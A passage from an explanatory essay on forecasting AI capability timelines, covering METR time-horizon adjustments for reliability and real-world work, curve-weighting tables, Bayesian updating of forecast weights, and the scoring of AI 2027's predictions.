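where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how sharply success falls with length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon 25 minutes, according to tdo, so the 80% figure was 5.5 times shorter. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that is a delay of about nine months. Among the models mentioned earlier, the ratio ranges from 3.5 to 10.6.

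The January note for METR points out that people can't usefully delegate some tasks to an AI unless it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because a mistake would be serious or hard to spot. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length and almost perfect grading. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no AI could score 99%, and every 99% horizon would come out as zero. Because METR fits one two-parameter curve to all the results, an AI that improves on the hardest tasks can also end up with a lower 80% horizon.

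The largest adjustment may be from benchmarks to ordinary work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) examines how much coding agents help OpenAI's own researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). A 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly three hours, a ninth of METR's 27 hours.

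At 80% reliability, Naam found gaps of 33-fold and 41-fold when he compared the same models. Against the extrapolated frontier on 1 September, the gaps were 133-fold for OpenAI and 177-fold for Google. The table converts each ratio into a delay, assuming that the real-work horizon also doubles every 3.6 months.

| Adjustment | Horizon shorter by a factor of | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 80% reliability instead of 50% | 3.5 to 10.6 | 7 to 12 months |
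| OpenAI's delegated tasks, 50% reliability | about 9 | 11 months |
| Real work, same models, 80% reliability | 33 to 41 | 18 to 19 months |
| Real work against the extrapolated frontier, 80% reliability | 133 to 177 | 25 to 27 months |

The forecaster shouldn't add these delays together, because they overlap and the best models in METR's tests may come from a different company. Each of the last two delays is about two to three times the 9.5-month wait for a one-month horizon, but shorter than the 63-month difference between d = 0.9 and d = 1.1 for the 125-year horizon.

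Naam thinks the gap is growing. If so, real-work horizons double more slowly, and a fixed delay is too small. Critics reply that the ECI may be the wrong basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible.

Other measurements also show that benchmark scores are an uneven guide to useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

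The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete paid online freelance projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis, from start to finish. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. An exponential through those two points reaches 50% about 5.5 months after July 2026, and a logistic with a ceiling of 100% takes 7.4 months. To reach 90%, the exponential takes 8.3 months and the logistic 17. Two points are too few for a forecast, but the choice of curve again matters more the further the threshold is from the data.

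### What a forecast should report

For each curve, a forecast should give the date, the weight, the reason for the weight, and an observation that would change the weight. The table does this for the worked example, with weights invented for illustration.

| Form | Weight | Reason | One working month | 125 working years | Doubling time when the horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
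| Exponential | 45% | longest record of fitting the data | Sep 2027 | Nov 2030 | 3.6 months |
| d = 0.9 | 25% | AI may be speeding up AI research | Aug 2027 | Feb 2029 | 2.7 months |
| d = 1.1 | 15% | research may get harder faster than AI helps | Sep 2027 | Jun 2034 | 4.6 months |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 15% | chips or money may run short | Sep 2027 | never | 4.2 months |

The last column lists what to watch. A doubling time near 2.7 months would favour d = 0.9. A doubling time above four months would be evidence against both d = 0.9 and the exponential, but it wouldn't show whether progress was slowing gradually or approaching a ceiling. That is a reason to track chips and spending as well.

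The forecaster can also calculate in advance how much a measurement would change the weights. If METR's error is about a factor of two in each direction, one standard deviation is 0.51 doublings. Each form's new weight is proportional to its old weight times exp(−z²/2), where z is the number of standard deviations between the measurement and that form's forecast. For November 2027, the forecasts are 389 hours at d = 0.9, 272 for the exponential, 230 for the logistic and 219 at d = 1.1. If METR measures a horizon of 400 hours that month, the weight on d = 0.9 rises from 25% to 43%, while the weight on the exponential falls only from 45% to 43%. A horizon of 2,600 hours six months later would put more than 98% on d = 0.9.

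Nobody has a set of 2,600-hour tasks, so the forecaster should name an observation that someone will be able to make. It could be a later doubling time on shorter tasks at higher reliability, the success rate on delegated work inside a company, or growth in computing power.

Forecasts also depend on conditions that a date alone doesn't show. Since August, Lifland and colleagues have said that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. They also publish the model's output separately from their own judgement, so readers can accept one and reject the other. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for mistakes in the model.

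Specific predictions can be scored later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, placed the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. Dividing the intervals since April 2025 by 0.65 moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026 a preliminary estimate of the pace had risen to 75%, which implies a takeoff between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. These estimates also depend on the scoring rule. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction, whereas counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84% on the same data. Forecasters who plan to be scored should choose the rule before the results come in.
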